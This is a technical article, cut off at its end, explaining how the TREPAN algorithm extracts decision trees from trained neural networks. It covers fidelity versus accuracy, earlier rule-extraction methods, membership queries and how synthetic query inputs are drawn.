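# TREPAN and the use of synthetic inputs to extract decision trees from neural networks

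## Background: decision trees, networks as oracles, and the shortage of data deep in a tree

TREPAN is an algorithm that explains a trained neural network by building a decision tree to imitate it. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, computer scientists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published it in 1996 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It addresses an old complaint that neural networks often predict well but store what they have learned in numerical weights that nobody can read. Even the small networks in Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), which describes TREPAN in full, had on average 267 weights and biases for a heart-disease task and over 2,600 for recognising protein-coding DNA. A decision tree with a dozen tests, by contrast, fits on a page. A tree that imitates a trained model so that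 people can read it in the model's place is called a surrogate tree.

Unlike ordinary tree-growing algorithms, TREPAN can add to its training data. When examples run short, as they do deep in a tree, it draws synthetic inputs and has the network classify them.

### How a tree grows

A decision tree classifies an input by a sequence of tests. Each internal node tests the input's features, each branch represents one outcome of the test, and each leaf assigns a class. Craven illustrates this with a made-up tree for heart disease. The first test concerns the resting electrocardiogram, and one of its three outcomes leads to a test of whether cholesterol exceeds 200. The path a patient takes from the root to a leaf also explains the patient's classification.

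The two standard algorithms for growing trees from data are C4.5, from artificial intelligence, and CART, from statistics. Both work from the top down. At the root, the algorithm tries every candidate test on all the training examples, keeps the best one and sends the examples down the branches of that test. It then does the same at each child node, using only the examples that arrived there, and never revises an earlier choice.

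"Best" needs a measure, and the usual one is information gain. Let S be the set of examples at a node and p_j the share of them that belongs to class j. The information needed to state the class of an example from S, in bits, is

$$\text{info}(S) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

This is zero when all the examples share a class, and one when two classes are equally common. A test T divides S into subsets S_1, S_2 and so on, and its gain is the drop in the information still needed:

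$$\text{gain}(T) = \text{info}(S) - \sum_i \frac{|S_i|}{|S|}\,\text{info}(S_i)$$

Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, gives a small example. Fourteen Saturday mornings are the data, nine of them suitable for some activity and five not, which makes info(S) 0.940 bits. One candidate test is the weather outlook:

| Outlook | Suitable | Unsuitable | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
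| Sunny | 2 | 3 | 0.971 |
| Overcast | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 3 | 2 | 0.971 |

The weighted average of the last column is 5/14 × 0.971 + 4/14 × 0 + 5/14 × 0.971 = 0.694, so splitting on outlook gains 0.246 bits. Splitting on humidity gains 0.151, on wind 0.048 and on temperature 0.029, so outlook goes at the root.

C4.5 by default uses a variant of information gain, the gain ratio, which penalises tests that split the examples into many small groups. CART commonly uses the Gini index, one minus the sum of the squared class shares. These differences matter little here, because all three measures estimate class shares by counting examples at the node and become unreliable when there are few.

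### Why imitate a network, and what counts as success

A decision tree grown directly from the training data can be readable, but it may predict less accurately than a neural network. On records of 303 heart patients from Cleveland, Craven and Shavlik found that their networks classified 84.5% of test patients correctly, while C4.5's trees classified 71.0% correctly. The owner of such a network will not want to replace it with the tree. But a doctor who relies on the network will want to know how it reaches its answers, and a researcher may want to know whether it has picked up on something in the data that nobody had noticed. Craven and Shavlik therefore set out to use the network and its training data to produce a description that people can understand and that classifies inputs in the same way as the network.

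The idea has lasted. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes surrogates as simpler models trained to mimic a "teacher" and lists TREPAN among the early methods. In *MotherTree*, Wang and Johansson (2026) still count small trees among the few kinds of model that people can inspect and audit directly.

Success at imitation is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the tree and the network give the same answer. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the true answer. Four invented patients are enough to separate the two:

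| Patient | Truth | Network | Tree | Tree accurate? | Tree faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disease | disease | disease | yes | yes |
| 2 | healthy | healthy | healthy | yes | yes |
| 3 | disease | healthy | healthy | no | yes |
| 4 | healthy | healthy | disease | no | no |

The network's accuracy is 3/4. The tree's fidelity is also 3/4, but its accuracy is 2/4, because it repeats the network's mistake on patient 3 and makes another on patient 4. If the tree had predicted "disease" for patient 3, its accuracy would have risen to 3/4 but its fidelity would have fallen to 2/4.

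The two measures constrain each other. Wherever the tree agrees with the network and the network is right, the tree is also right, so the tree's accuracy cannot fall below its fidelity plus the network's accuracy minus one. In the example of the four patients, the tree's accuracy is exactly this minimum, 3/4 + 3/4 − 1 = 2/4. In practice, a surrogate can match its network closely but predict the real outcomes much less well. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in the real costs, while a plain linear model trained on the real costs accounted for 78%. *Smoothing the Black-Box* (2026) used synthetic data to copy opaque models and found that smoothing the copies during training often raised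 their accuracy but lowered their fidelity, so a gain in accuracy does not prove that a surrogate tree has become more faithful.

### Running out of examples

Every test divides the examples among its branches, and a node can learn only from those that reach it. Craven and Shavlik tested their heart-disease trees by ten-fold cross-validation: they split the 303 patients into ten parts and trained ten times, each time leaving out a different part for testing. That leaves about 273 patients to train on. If every test had two outcomes and divided its patients evenly, the supply would dwindle like this:

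| Depth | Nodes at this depth | Examples per node |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 1 | 273 |
| 1 | 2 | 137 |
| 2 | 4 | 68 |
| 3 | 8 | 34 |
| 4 | 16 | 17 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 or 9 |

Real trees are lopsided, so some nodes at depth five hold more than this and others hold fewer.

Eight examples are very few for choosing among many tests. Suppose that a node holds four patients with the disease and four without, and that each patient has thirteen features, as in the heart data, but every feature is a fair coin toss unrelated to the disease. Each feature has a 7% chance (18 in 256) of separating the two groups with at most one mistake, and the chance that at least one of the thirteen does so is about 61%. The resulting split gains at least 0.549 bits, more than twice the gain from outlook in Quinlan's example, even though the feature is unrelated to the disease. At the root, with 273 patients, an unrelated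 two-way feature gains less than 0.003 bits on average. In one respect, the real heart data make chance splits even more likely, because five of the thirteen features are continuous and each can be split at several thresholds. Some of the real features do bear on the disease, but with eight patients the algorithm cannot reliably tell which.

C4.5 does little to prevent such splits as it grows the tree. By default, it requires only that a test send at least two examples down each of two branches. Afterwards it prunes subtrees that the data do not seem to support, but pruning only removes bad splits and does not find better ones. Craven and Shavlik judged that splits near the bottom of a tree are "often poorly chosen" for this reason. Li, Song and colleagues (2022), in a survey of methods that combine trees with networks, give the same reason why trees tend to generalise less well than networks.

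### The network as oracle

When a tree is trained to predict heart disease, the only remedy for this shortage is more patients, each of whom somebody has to diagnose. Labelled data is easier to obtain when the tree is trained to model a network's behaviour, because the network can classify any input the tree-building algorithm submits with a single calculation. A network used in this way is called an oracle, and submitting an input to obtain its class is called a membership query. The term comes from computational learning theory, where *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studied how a learner can identify an unknown concept by asking an oracle different kinds of questions.

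The first use of the oracle is to relabel the training examples. For imitation, the network's prediction is the correct label, even when it is wrong about the patient. But relabelling adds no inputs, so a node with eight patients still has eight. Wang and Johansson ran a comparable test with CART, taking labels from TabPFN, a large pre-trained network for tabular data. On two-class tasks with at most 200 training examples, the relabelled trees were no better than ordinary CART trees, scoring 0.659 against 0.670 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With up to 1,000 examples, relabelled CART ranked first of all the tree-learning methods in the comparison. These scores measure accuracy against the truth and don't directly measure fidelity, but they are consistent with the arithmetic above, since better labels help little at a node with very few examples.

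The algorithm can also get more data by drawing query instances, which are synthetic inputs from outside the training data, and having the oracle label them. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, measured how many of these a tree needs before its structure stops depending on chance. Their oracle was a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. They held one forest fixed and grew a surrogate tree from it 100 times, with fresh synthetic inputs each time. The 100 trees all had the same structure when up to a million inputs were allowed per node, but not when the limit was 10,000 or 100,000. On real data from 836 people who had answered an 88-question depression screening, some splits used all 500,000 synthetic inputs allowed, and the most common tree still appeared in only 86 of 100 runs.

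High fidelity required far fewer inputs. In the simulated case, the trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of new inputs, and raising the limit from 10,000 to a million barely changed that. This is probably because ranking two nearly tied tests takes a very large sample, but both tests imitate the oracle about equally well. Someone who wants to read the tree as an account of the network has reason to care which test is chosen. For fidelity alone, most of the benefit of synthetic inputs probably comes from increasing the number of examples at a node from eight to hundreds or thousands.

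### Which inputs?

The network can label any input, and a computer can generate unlimited inputs, but realistic ones are harder to get. *GEAR* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compresses large tabular networks into small models, points out that a real table provides only finitely many points at which to query the large network. Any other point is a guess about what inputs look like.

The crudest guess treats every possible value of every feature as equally likely. A better one, which TREPAN's own sampling starts from, uses each feature's marginal distribution, meaning the distribution of that feature regardless of the others. But drawing features separately can produce impossible combinations. If half the patients in a hospital are under 40 and a fifth of all patients have smoked for more than 40 years, about one in ten synthetic patients will have smoked for longer than they have lived.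 Such a combination, which does not occur in the real distribution, is an off-support input. The oracle still returns a class for it, although no training example indicated what that class should be, and the tree may then use tests to reproduce the network's classifications of impossible patients.

Wasted tests would matter less if a tree could copy its model perfectly. The 2026 survey on combinatorial optimisation cites a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest has an equivalent single tree, but that tree may be too large to read. Craven designed TREPAN on the conjecture that in many domains no concise tree matches the network exactly. In those domains, a tree limited to, say, fifteen tests must disagree with the network on some inputs, and the inputs used to grow the tree largely determine which ones. Craven accepts that uniform sampling is reasonable for someone who wants the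 tree to be equally faithful over the whole input space, but he prefers to concentrate fidelity where real examples are likely to fall.

Fidelity, in other words, always belongs to some distribution of inputs D:

$$F_D = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,\text{tree}(x) = \text{network}(x)\,]$$

Researchers usually measure fidelity on held-out data, which are real inputs from the same distribution as the training data, set aside for testing. Craven gives two reasons for this. These inputs were not used to build the tree, so the estimate is unbiased, and they occur with the same frequencies as in the real domain. Fidelity can change when the data come from a different distribution, even if the tree and the network stay the same. For example, a tree might agree with its network on every patient up to the age of 70 and on none above it. Its fidelity would be 95% in a hospital where 5% of patients are over 70,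 and 60% in one where 40% are.

Something similar happened when Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian housing data from the middle 80% of incomes and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate accounted for about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions on middle incomes, nearly the same share on the highest tenth, and 29% on the lowest tenth. A score from held-out data did not indicate which tail the surrogate would fit poorly.

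Synthetic inputs introduce another distribution, the one they are drawn from. Qin and colleagues point out that if it matches the real inputs poorly, imitation drifts away from the real distribution, and drawing more of the same inputs does not correct this. Anyone using a method like TREPAN therefore has to answer two linked questions: which distribution the extra inputs should come from, and for which distribution the resulting tree is faithful to the network.

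## Before 1996: from searching a network's weights to learning from its answers

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, researchers who wanted to understand a trained network mostly tried to rewrite it as if-then rules. They searched through possible rules and checked each one against the network, often by examining its weights. Craven and Shavlik contributed to this work before they began to treat rule extraction as a learning problem, in which an algorithm queries the network and learns from its answers.

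### Rules for a small network

Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, explain the task with a perceptron, a network without hidden units. It has five true-or-false inputs, x1 to x5, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. A true input contributes its weight and a false one contributes nothing. The output is on when

$$6x_1 + 4x_2 + 4x_3 - 4x_5 - 9 > 0$$

Suppose that x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false. The sum is then 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. A true x3 can only raise it, and x4 has no effect. So the rule "if x1 and x2 and not x5, then on" holds for every input that meets its conditions. It is also as general as it can be, because without "not x5" the sum could fall to −3. Three such rules describe the network completely:

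- x1 and x2 and x3
- x1 and x2 and not x5
- x1 and x3 and not x5

A network this small has only 32 possible inputs, so one could list them all with their classes and summarise the list. Craven thought this might work for small problems, but his task of recognising protein-coding DNA had 64 features. Even if each feature had only two values, there would be 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs.

### Searching for rules

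There are even more possible rules than possible inputs. A conjunctive rule, which joins its conditions with "and", can require each feature to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, so n true-or-false features allow 3ⁿ rules. The perceptron's five features allow 243 rules, and 64 features allow about 3.4 × 10³⁰.

Saito and Nakano (1988), who developed one of the first extraction methods, searched from short rules to long ones and cut the search down in two ways. They limited the number of conditions in a rule, and they considered only combinations of conditions that occurred together in the training examples. With at most k conditions, the number of candidates is

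$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} 2^i$$

This is manageable for small k, but some networks have no valid short rules.

To test a rule, Saito and Nakano ran the network twice. First they switched on the inputs that the rule required to be true and switched off all the others. Then they also switched on the inputs that the rule required to be false. They accepted the rule if the network gave the right class the first time and a different one the second time. Craven points out that this test can accept false rules. Suppose the network's real rule is "x1 and not x2 and not x3 and not x4", and the search allows only two negative conditions. The rule "x1 and not x2 and not x3" passes, because x4 is off in both runs.

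### Searching one unit at a time

Other researchers, including Fu (1991), treated each hidden or output unit as a small perceptron, searched for combinations of its inputs that would switch it on, and then combined the rules for all the units. For example, if the output is on when hidden unit 1 is on, and hidden unit 1 is on when x1 and x2 are true, then the output is on when x1 and x2 are true.

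Within a single unit, the sign of a weight shows which way an input pushes. An input with a positive weight can only help to switch the unit on, so there is no need to consider rules that require it to be false. This reduces the number of possible rules from 3ⁿ to 2ⁿ. For 64 true-or-false inputs, the formulas give these totals:

| Longest rule allowed | Candidates, directions unknown | Candidates, directions known |
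|---|---|---|
| 3 conditions | 341,505 | 43,745 |
| 5 conditions | 254 million | 8.3 million |
| 10 conditions | 170 trillion | 184 billion |
| No limit | 3.4 × 10³⁰ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Trying the largest weights first also shrinks the search. In the perceptron, x1 has the largest weight, so if x1 alone cannot switch the output on, no other single input can. Sethi and Yoo (1994) calculated a bound on the size of the reduced search. It still grows exponentially, and at 64 inputs it is about a tenth of 2⁶⁴.

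Towell and Shavlik (1993) looked for m-of-n rules, which are more compact and hold when at least m of their n conditions hold. The perceptron's three rules become one, which requires x1 and at least two of x2, x3 and "not x5". A rule requiring at least five of ten conditions replaces 252 conjunctive rules. According to Duch's *Understanding the data*, the method groups connections with similar weights, gives each group its average weight and removes groups that do not affect the output. It then readjusts the units' thresholds and writes one rule per unit. Grouping reduces the search from many separate weights to a few groups.

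This works only if the weights fall into groups. Towell and Shavlik designed the method for networks whose starting weights came from a set of roughly correct rules, and in those networks the weights stayed fairly well grouped after training. For ordinary networks, Craven and Shavlik had to add a term that encouraged grouping to the training procedure. Craven later objected to such special training because it changes what a network tends to learn. If an ordinary network suits the problem best, rules extracted from a specially trained network don't explain the ordinary one.

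Unit-by-unit methods also assume that every hidden unit is either on or off, although many take values in between. For example, an output might be on when the values of two hidden units sum to more than 0.8. If both values are 0.45, the output is on, but a method that rounds each unit down to "off" will predict that the output is off.

Even a successful search could produce unreadable rules. Because each hidden unit gets its own set of rules, the description tends to grow with the network, even if the larger network has learned nothing more complicated. A hidden unit may also mean little on its own, because networks often spread one meaningful feature over many units.

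Towell's 1991 thesis nevertheless found that extracted rules often classified new examples more accurately than the network they came from, according to its abstract in the publication list of the University of Wisconsin Machine Learning Research Group. Rules that are more accurate than the network must disagree with it on some examples, so they cannot be perfectly faithful to it.

### Proving rules with intervals

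Gallant (1993) devised a test that never accepts a false rule. It fixes the inputs in the rule, lets the others vary over their full range, and calculates layer by layer the lowest and highest values each unit could take. If the output is on across its whole range, the rule is valid. For "x1 and x2 and not x5", the perceptron's sum ranges from 1 to 5, so the rule passes.

Hidden layers make the calculated ranges too wide, because the test treats hidden units as if they varied independently. Suppose one hidden unit copies x3, another has the value 1 − x3, and the output is on when they sum to more than 0.5. They always sum to 1, so the output is always on. But each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so the calculated sum ranges from 0 to 2, and the test cannot confirm that the output is always on. It can only confirm "if x3, then on" and "if not x3, then on", two rules with unnecessary conditions.

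In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun narrowed the ranges with validity interval analysis, which works backwards from the output as well as forwards from the inputs. In the example, assume that the output is off. The two hidden units then sum to at most 0.5, so neither can exceed 0.5. For the first unit, this means x3 must be at most 0.5, and for the second, x3 must be at least 0.5. Both units must then equal 0.5, so their sum is 1, which contradicts the assumption. The output can therefore never be off, and one rule without conditions is enough. Thrun computes the ranges by linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values that a set of linear constraints allows.

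Validity interval analysis requires the units' activations to change smoothly and in one direction as their inputs rise, but the network needs no special training, and the features can be discrete or continuous. However, the analysis still treats the hidden units within a layer as independent. Suppose the example is extended to ten inputs, each with its own pair of hidden units, and the output is on when all twenty units sum to more than 9.5. The true sum is always 10, so the output is always on. Gallant's test can confirm only rules that fix all ten inputs, so it needs 1,024 rules. Thrun's can confirm rules that fix nine, but it still needs at least 512.

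The example is artificial, but Craven reports that validity interval analysis often extracted rules that were too specific, and Duch describes its rules as numerous. The method also lacked an efficient way to choose which rules to test. For continuous features, Thrun started from a training example and widened its values step by step into intervals, for instance from "x1 is 0.5" to "x1 is between 0.3 and 0.5". He had not described a search for data with both discrete and continuous features, such as the heart-disease records.

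Craven noticed that the methods that worked on the widest range of networks scaled worst to large problems. Alexander and Mozer's (1995) method, for example, could find the best m-of-n rule for a unit by comparing a number of templates that grew only with the square of the number of inputs, but it required discrete features and individually meaningful hidden units.

### Extraction as learning

*Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) proposed treating rule extraction as a learning problem, where the concept to learn is how the network classifies inputs. The learner uses the training examples and can also query the network. The paper gave one algorithm for conjunctive rules and another for m-of-n rules.

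Their queries were subset queries, which Angluin had studied. A subset query checks whether the network puts every input in a specified region of the input space in a given class. A rule's conditions also define a region, so a query on that region tests the rule.

The perceptron shows why such queries can replace a search. Take one input that switches the output on, say with x1 to x4 true and x5 false. Treat all five values as the conditions of a rule, then try to drop the conditions one at a time. Each attempt takes one subset query, and a condition stays out only if the output is on throughout the enlarged region:

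| Condition to drop | Lowest sum in the region | Always on? | Conditions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| x4 | 5 | yes | x1, x2, x3, not x5 |
| not x5 | 1 | yes | x1, x2, x3 |
| x3 | −3 | no | x1, x2, x3 |
| x2 | −3 | no | x1, x2, x3 |
| x1 | −5 | no | x1, x2, x3 |

Five queries have turned one example into one of the three most general rules. Trying to drop x3 before "not x5" would have produced a different one, "x1 and x2 and not x5". With 64 features, each rule takes 64 queries, so the total number of queries depends mainly on how many rules are needed to describe the network and much less on how many rules are possible.

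In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik found their method more efficient than conventional search. However, Craven later listed their paper, along with papers by Saito and Nakano, Towell and Shavlik, and Thrun, as evidence that conjunctive descriptions of networks are often very large and incomprehensible.

### From regions to single inputs

For TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik replaced subset queries with membership queries, which are requests for the class of a single input. Craven gives three reasons. Membership queries are simpler and take less computation to answer. They work with almost any model, including a committee of networks or a method that classifies by comparison with stored examples. Finally, nobody had a fully satisfactory way to answer subset queries for networks with hidden layers. Validity interval analysis could answer them, but it might fail to confirm a true rule, and in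 the procedure above each such failure would keep an unnecessary condition in the rule.

With this change, researchers could no longer be certain how the network classified a whole region. A "yes" to a subset query applies to every input in the region, but a membership query gives the class of only one input. If the network gives a thousand inputs from the region the same class, exceptions are probably rare among inputs drawn in the same way, but they may be common among inputs drawn differently.

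However, the certainty of a subset query can be unhelpful. If the region includes off-support inputs, such as patients who have smoked for longer than they have lived, and the network classifies a few of them differently from the rule, the answer is "no", even if the rule holds for every real patient. Saito and Nakano partly avoided this problem by considering only combinations found in the training data. Membership queries let the algorithm concentrate on realistic inputs, but the method must then include a choice of distribution, which a subset query does not require.

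### Why a tree

Craven also blamed the rules themselves for some of the 1994 method's difficulties. To add a rule, a method that builds rules from examples needs an example that no existing rule covers, and such examples become harder to find as the rules accumulate. The perceptron's output is on for 8 of its 32 possible inputs, so a learner that draws inputs at random needs four draws on average to find the first. The rule "x1 and x2 and x3" covers four of the eight, and finding one of the remaining four takes eight draws on average. After the rule "x1 and x2 and not x5" is added, only two are left, and the average rises to sixteen. In a large input space, the last uncovered inputs may be too rare to find.

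Every input to a decision tree follows some path to a leaf, so even a tree with a single leaf classifies every input. The algorithm no longer has to look for uncovered inputs and can look for leaves where the tree disagrees with the network, which Craven considers a much simpler problem.

Growing a tree also gives the user some control over its size. TREPAN starts with a single leaf and adds tests where they are likely to increase fidelity most, so the user can stop when the tree is as large as they are willing to read. According to Craven, none of the earlier methods let users trade fidelity for simplicity in a controlled way. But the training data alone may not supply enough inputs at each leaf for the algorithm to judge where the tree disagrees with the network.

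## 1996: how TREPAN models the inputs and draws new ones

When too few training examples reach a node, TREPAN makes up the shortage by drawing synthetic inputs, called query instances. The setting min_sample is the number of inputs, real plus synthetic, that a node must have before TREPAN labels or splits it. If m training examples reach the node, TREPAN draws min_sample − m more inputs and has the network classify them. Craven and Shavlik set min_sample to 1,000 in their conference paper, and Craven raised it to 10,000 in his thesis. At the thesis setting, with 273 training patients, 9,727 of the 10,000 inputs at the root are synthetic. At a node that only eight patients reach, 9,992 are synthetic, so TREPAN's choices there depend almost entirely on how it draws the synthetic inputs.

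### Even coverage or realistic inputs

With many features, uniform draws can differ greatly from the realistic inputs that Craven preferred. Suppose that ten yes-or-no symptoms occur independently and each affects 5% of patients. About 60% of real patients have none of the ten, and only about 6 in 100,000 have five or more. Uniform sampling gives each symptom to half of the synthetic patients, so only 1 in 1,024 has no symptoms and 62% have five or more. A tree grown from these inputs would use most of its tests to separate patients whom a doctor will hardly ever see.

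Real inputs are the most realistic, and Craven points out that some fields have plenty whose true class nobody knows. Biologists, for example, have large amounts of DNA sequence that they have not yet characterised. Such data can train the tree even though they cannot train the network, because the tree needs only the network's answer. A robot's stored sensor readings or a good simulator could also supply inputs. Craven obtained 16,623 inputs for a lift-control network by running it for 30 simulated hours in a model of a ten-storey building.

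Real inputs preserve every relationship between features, but a fixed collection of them still runs out, though later than the training data. If one real input in a thousand reaches a node, finding 10,000 for that node takes about ten million unlabelled inputs. Craven had records for only 303 patients in the heart-disease data. By default, TREPAN therefore fits an instance model to the training data and draws its query instances from that model.

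### Modelling one feature at a time

The default instance model consists of the marginal distribution of each feature. For a discrete feature, TREPAN records how often each value occurs in the training examples and draws values with the same frequencies. If 30% of the patients have a certain type of chest pain, about 30% of the synthetic patients will too. TREPAN never draws a value that is missing from the examples. If 1% of the population has some value, there is a 6% chance that it will be missing from a sample of 273 patients, and a 92% chance that it will be missing from a sample of eight.

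Counting does not work for a continuous feature, because few examples share exactly the same value and new patients may have values in between. Here TREPAN uses a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve over each observed value and averages the curves. If the m examples have the values μ_1 to μ_m, the estimated density at x is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\, e^{-\frac{(x-\mu_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

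where σ is the width of each curve. The thesis has a misprint in the exponent. The correct form appears in John and Langley (2013), in *Estimating Continuous Distributions in Bayesian Classifiers*, a paper that first came out in 1995 and that Craven cites. Its method uses the same width. To draw from the estimate, an algorithm picks one of the m observed values at random and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. With 273 patients, σ is about 0.06.

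That number has no units, so its effect depends on the units used to record the feature. Suppose a hospital measures cholesterol in milligrams per decilitre, with typical values around 240. Noise of 0.06 is then negligible, and every synthetic patient has almost exactly the cholesterol of some real patient. If the hospital records the same measurements in grams per decilitre, typical values are around 0.24, and noise of 0.06 is equivalent to 60 milligrams per decilitre. The same rule therefore blurs the second estimate a thousand times more than the first, even though the patients are the same.

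The rule makes more sense for features on a scale such as 0 to 1. Even then, if the observed values fill the range evenly, about 5% of the draws fall outside it with 273 examples. With eight examples, the width is 0.35, the curves merge into nearly a single bell curve, and more than a quarter of the draws fall outside the range.

John and Langley note that every rule for setting the width makes assumptions about the shape of the distribution that hold for only some distributions. The rule 1/√m is consistent, meaning that the estimate converges on the true density as the number of examples, m, grows. This happens because the width shrinks to zero while m times the width, which equals √m, grows without limit. But convergence can be slow when the units are small. If cholesterol values were spread evenly over 400 milligrams per decilitre, a given value would have on average √m/200 patients within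 one width of it. That is 0.08 for 273 patients, and reaching ten would take four million patients. If the same values were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average for 273 patients would be 33.

For drawing inputs, a width that is too small probably does less harm than one that is too large. A small width produces near-copies of real values, which are realistic but add little to the training examples, whereas a large width can blur differences that the network relies on.

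John and Langley tested kernel estimates of this width in a naive Bayes classifier, which treats features as independent within each class. On data about types of glass, accuracy was 66.2% with kernel estimates and 42.9% with a single bell curve per feature. On the Cleveland heart data, the kernel estimates did worse, with 80.0% against 83.3%. These results measure classification accuracy using separate estimates for each class, so they don't directly show how realistic TREPAN's draws are. But they suggest that with a few hundred patients, a more flexible model of a single feature can be worse than a simpler one.

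### Five features that are always equal

Even a perfect model of every marginal distribution would leave out the links between features. Suppose five departments of a hospital record the same yes-or-no fact about each patient, so that five features, x1 to x5, are always equal. Half of all patients have "yes" for all five and the other half have "no". Drawing each feature independently gives 32 equally likely combinations, but only two of them occur in reality. On average, 15 of every 16 synthetic inputs are therefore off-support inputs.

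This can make the tree more complicated than it needs to be. Suppose the network outputs "on" when at least three of the five features are "yes". A test of x1 alone matches the network's output for every real input, but for only 69% (11 in 16) of the synthetic ones. TREPAN may therefore add conditions on x2 to x5, although they make no difference for any real patient.

Craven and Shavlik's conference paper describes only marginal distributions fitted to the training data. In that version, the oracle draws the inputs as well as labelling them. TREPAN gives it the conditions that an input must meet, and the oracle fills in the values at random. In his thesis, Craven separates drawing from labelling and refits the marginals at nodes further down the tree, which partly accounts for the dependencies between features that the marginals miss.

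A global instance model is fitted once to all the training data, while a local one is fitted only to the training examples that reach a particular node. The local model still draws each feature independently, but its examples have all passed through the same tests, so it reflects how the other features vary with the outcomes of those tests.

If the root tests x1 in the example with five equal features, all the training examples on the "yes" side also have "yes" for x2 to x5. A model refitted to those examples draws only "yes" for all five, so every draw is possible as far as these features are concerned. The network outputs "on" each time, and TREPAN can stop splitting there. With the global model, each of x2 to x5 would be "yes" only half the time even with x1 fixed, so 15 draws in 16 would still be impossible.

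If the root tests x6, which is independent of the other five features, then on each side of the split half of the patients have "yes" for all of x1 to x5 and half have "no". The refitted marginals are the same as before, and only 1 draw in 16 is a possible patient. A local model can capture links between the features that the tree has tested and the rest, but it misses links among the untested features, which are the ones TREPAN is most likely to test next.

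### When TREPAN refits the model

The drawback of refitting is that a local model is based on fewer examples than the model it replaces. TREPAN therefore adopts a new model only if the training examples at the node differ significantly from those used to fit the model at the nearest ancestor that has its own. Otherwise it keeps the ancestor's model.

TREPAN makes this comparison separately for each feature that the tests on the path have not constrained. For a discrete feature it uses a χ² test. Let A be the examples at the node and B those at the ancestor, with m_A and m_B examples in total, of which m_A^i and m_B^i have the i-th of v possible values. The statistic is

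$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{v} \frac{\left(\sqrt{m_B/m_A}\; m_A^i - \sqrt{m_A/m_B}\; m_B^i\right)^2}{m_A^i + m_B^i}$$

The statistic is zero when every value has the same share in both sets, and it grows as the shares move apart. If the root has 100 examples and the test of x1 sends 50 to the "yes" side, x2 is "yes" for 50 of the 100 examples at the root and for all 50 on the "yes" side. The statistic is then 37.5, which is far too large to be due to chance.

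For a continuous feature, TREPAN uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let S_A(x) be the share of examples in A with values below x, and S_B(x) the same for B. The test looks for the value of x at which these shares differ most:

$$D = \max_x \,\lvert S_A(x) - S_B(x) \rvert$$

It then calculates approximately how often chance would produce a gap of at least D between two samples from the same distribution:

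$$Q(\lambda) = 2\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} (-1)^{j-1} e^{-2j^2\lambda^2}, \qquad \lambda = \left(\sqrt{m_e} + 0.12 + \frac{0.11}{\sqrt{m_e}}\right) D, \qquad m_e = \frac{m_A m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

If Q is below the significance level, TREPAN treats the two distributions as different.

A difference in any one feature triggers a new model, so testing more features makes a false alarm more likely. With twelve independent features each tested at the 10% level, at least one false alarm would occur 72% of the time. TREPAN applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the overall level by the number of tests. Craven set the overall level to 10%, so with twelve features each test uses a level of 0.83%. He chose a fairly lenient overall level because the correction is conservative.

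Suppose that the path has constrained one of the thirteen features in the heart data and that the model in use is the root's, fitted to 273 patients. With the number of tests held at twelve, the formulas give the smallest gap in a continuous feature that leads TREPAN to refit:

| Training patients at the node | Smallest gap D |
|---|---|
| 137 | 17 percentage points |
| 68 | 22 |
| 34 | 29 |
| 17 | 40 |
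| 8 | 56 |

Suppose that half of all patients are over 55. If the eight patients at a node are all over 55, the gap at that age is 50 points, which is not enough. Unless the gap is wider at some other age, or another feature differs more, TREPAN keeps drawing ages from the root's model, and half of the synthetic patients at this node will be 55 or younger.

TREPAN can miss even a perfect link between features in this way. Suppose one of the thirteen-feature domains contains the five equal features, the ancestor has 16 examples, and a test of x1 sends eight to each side. On the "yes" side, x2 to x5 are always "yes", but the χ² statistic for each of them is only 6, and TREPAN would need about 9.6 to replace the ancestor's model. It therefore keeps that model, and 15 in 16 of the inputs it draws for this node are impossible.

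The tests are also stricter than their nominal significance level. They assume that the two samples are independent, but the node's examples are a subset of the ancestor's, which makes the two sets more alike. If half of the ancestor's examples reach the node, chance differences in the share of a value have only a third of the variance that the χ² test allows for. TREPAN will therefore find fewer spurious differences than intended, but also miss more real ones.

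When TREPAN keeps an ancestor's model, it also keeps any earlier corrections to that model. For example, if it refits the model just below a test of x1, nodes further down can inherit a model in which x2 to x5 are already correct. Local refitting is therefore most useful high in the tree, where examples are plentiful, and least useful near the bottom, where TREPAN relies most on synthetic inputs. This may be one reason Craven found almost no difference in fidelity between trees grown with local models and those grown with global models.

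### Drawing an input that reaches the node

Whichever model it uses, TREPAN has to draw inputs that would reach the node in question. If the path includes the condition x1 > 0.4, TREPAN draws x1 from the part of its distribution above 0.4. An m-of-n test is harder to satisfy, because an input can pass it in several ways. Craven's procedure, called DrawInstance, works as follows:

1. Restrict the distribution of each feature to the values that the single-feature tests on the path allow.
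2. For each m-of-n test, calculate how likely each of its conditions is to hold under the restricted distributions. Choose one condition at random, with odds in proportion to these probabilities, and impose it. Repeat until the test is certain to be passed.
3. Draw a value for every feature independently from its restricted distribution.

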